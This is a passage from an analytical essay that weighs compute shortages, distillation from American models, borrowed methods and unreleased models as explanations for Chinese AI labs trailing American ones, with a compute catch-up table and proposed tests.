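| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 145 |
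| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 2.4 × 10^25 | Assumes 35 trillion tokens | 155.5 (preliminary) |

R1 matched Grok 3 with about a ninetieth of the compute. Grok 4 took seven or eight times as much compute as GPT-5 and still scored lower, so a lab can waste a compute advantage. Similarly, Moonshot produced the leading Chinese model of the summer, although companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba are far larger.

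The lag can also be read as evidence that Chinese labs lack compute. It has lasted for almost four years, and in that time no Chinese model has led the index, even briefly. China has many capable researchers, and Liang himself saw almost no gap in talent, so if Chinese labs had as much compute as they needed, one of them should occasionally have come first.

One way to judge between these readings is to run the earlier catch-up calculation backwards. If a lab always has the same fraction of the leader's compute, its lag implies how fast the compute needed to match a model must be falling:

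yearly fall in compute needed = (leader's compute ÷ lab's compute)^(12 ÷ lag in months)

| Leader's advantage in compute | 5-month lag | 7-month lag | 12-month lag | 18-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 250-fold | 52-fold | 10-fold | 5-fold |
| 20 times | 1,300-fold | 170-fold | 20-fold | 7-fold |

For Chinese models to lag by only seven months on average, the compute needed for a given capability would have to fall at least fiftyfold a year. That is much faster than Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold for algorithmic progress, though close to the sixtyfold that MIRI found for followers. Chinese models therefore score better than their chips and ordinary algorithmic progress would predict. But Liang said DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind with a twentieth of the compute, which implies a sevenfold to twentyfold fall each year and needs no special explanation. (In the same passage,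 he also gave lags of six to 12 months and of two years.) Either the benchmarks understate the gap, or something besides compute and general progress is helping Chinese labs keep up.

### What else could explain the lag

Distillation from American models is the obvious candidate, but its extent is hard to establish. A commenter on the forum thread *DeepSeek pause fundraise after comments on compute gap to US leaked* quotes an allegation, apparently by Anthropic against Alibaba, of 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April and June 2026. Even at 5,000 tokens each, these would total 144 billion tokens, or 0.4 per cent of a 35-trillion-token training set. That is too little to replace pretraining but a lot for post-training, and it could supply some of the high-quality examples that Liang said were scarce.

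scaling01 looked for signs of distillation in the timing of Chinese progress. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones since about the autumn of 2025, despite having less compute. Distillation could be the reason, but so could tuning models to well-known public tests, or the simple advantage of knowing which methods already work. scaling01 also compared only the two fastest-improving Chinese labs, which may just have been lucky.

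Borrowed methods are harder to separate from a lab's own skill. Once OpenAI had shown that RL could produce strong reasoning models, others could pursue the same idea without spending compute on all the failed alternatives. Catching up therefore takes less compute than leading, so a Chinese lab could have enough to follow American labs closely but too little to explore new directions at their pace, which is roughly what Lin described.

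The measured lag is too short because it leaves out unreleased models. Tang Jie, co-founder of Zhipu, warned at AGI-Next that the gap might be widening because American labs keep many of their models private. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview starting on 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 thinks longer safety testing in American labs might add another month to the true gap. In July scaling01 also argued that K3 looked close to the frontier only because OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet released their next models. The later scores of 169 and 174 support that explanation.

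New hardware takes time to affect results, so the 2026 scores mostly reflect chips that labs obtained earlier. If most of DeepSeek's chips arrived only a month or two before the May meeting, it must have done most of V4's training with far fewer chips, and its next model may improve more than the trend suggests. But the November rule on rented chips can't have affected any model now on sale, and American labs have only begun to show what they can do with their newest clusters.

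### Evidence that would settle the question

The most telling result would be a Chinese model that reached some important ability before any American lab had released a model with it. Neither distillation nor a published method could easily explain that. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview provides a partial test, because outsiders could not train on its answers. If scaling01's trends hold, Moonshot will match Mythos Preview's score around 23 December 2026, and Chinese labs as a whole will match it in March 2027. But Anthropic released the nearly as capable Fable 5 in June, so Chinese labs have had about half a year to learn from that model.

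Tighter limits on distillation and on rented chips should affect Chinese models at different times. A lab that can no longer collect Claude's answers would probably fall behind within a few months, in its next round of post-training. The damage from losing rented chips should appear later, because a lab can still release the models it has already trained, and should be greatest in models that need a large new pretraining run. If the lag stays at five to eight months through 2027 despite both limits, neither distillation nor rented chips were as important as American officials think.

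A Chinese lab that obtained something like Liang's 200,000 Ascends would provide the most direct test of whether compute is holding it back. If its next large model caught up with the American ones, the shortage of chips was probably the main obstacle. If it stayed half a year behind, labelled data, research experience or Huawei's software would be a better explanation. Its scores on new tests that the lab could not have prepared for would be more informative than the benchmark results it chose to publish.
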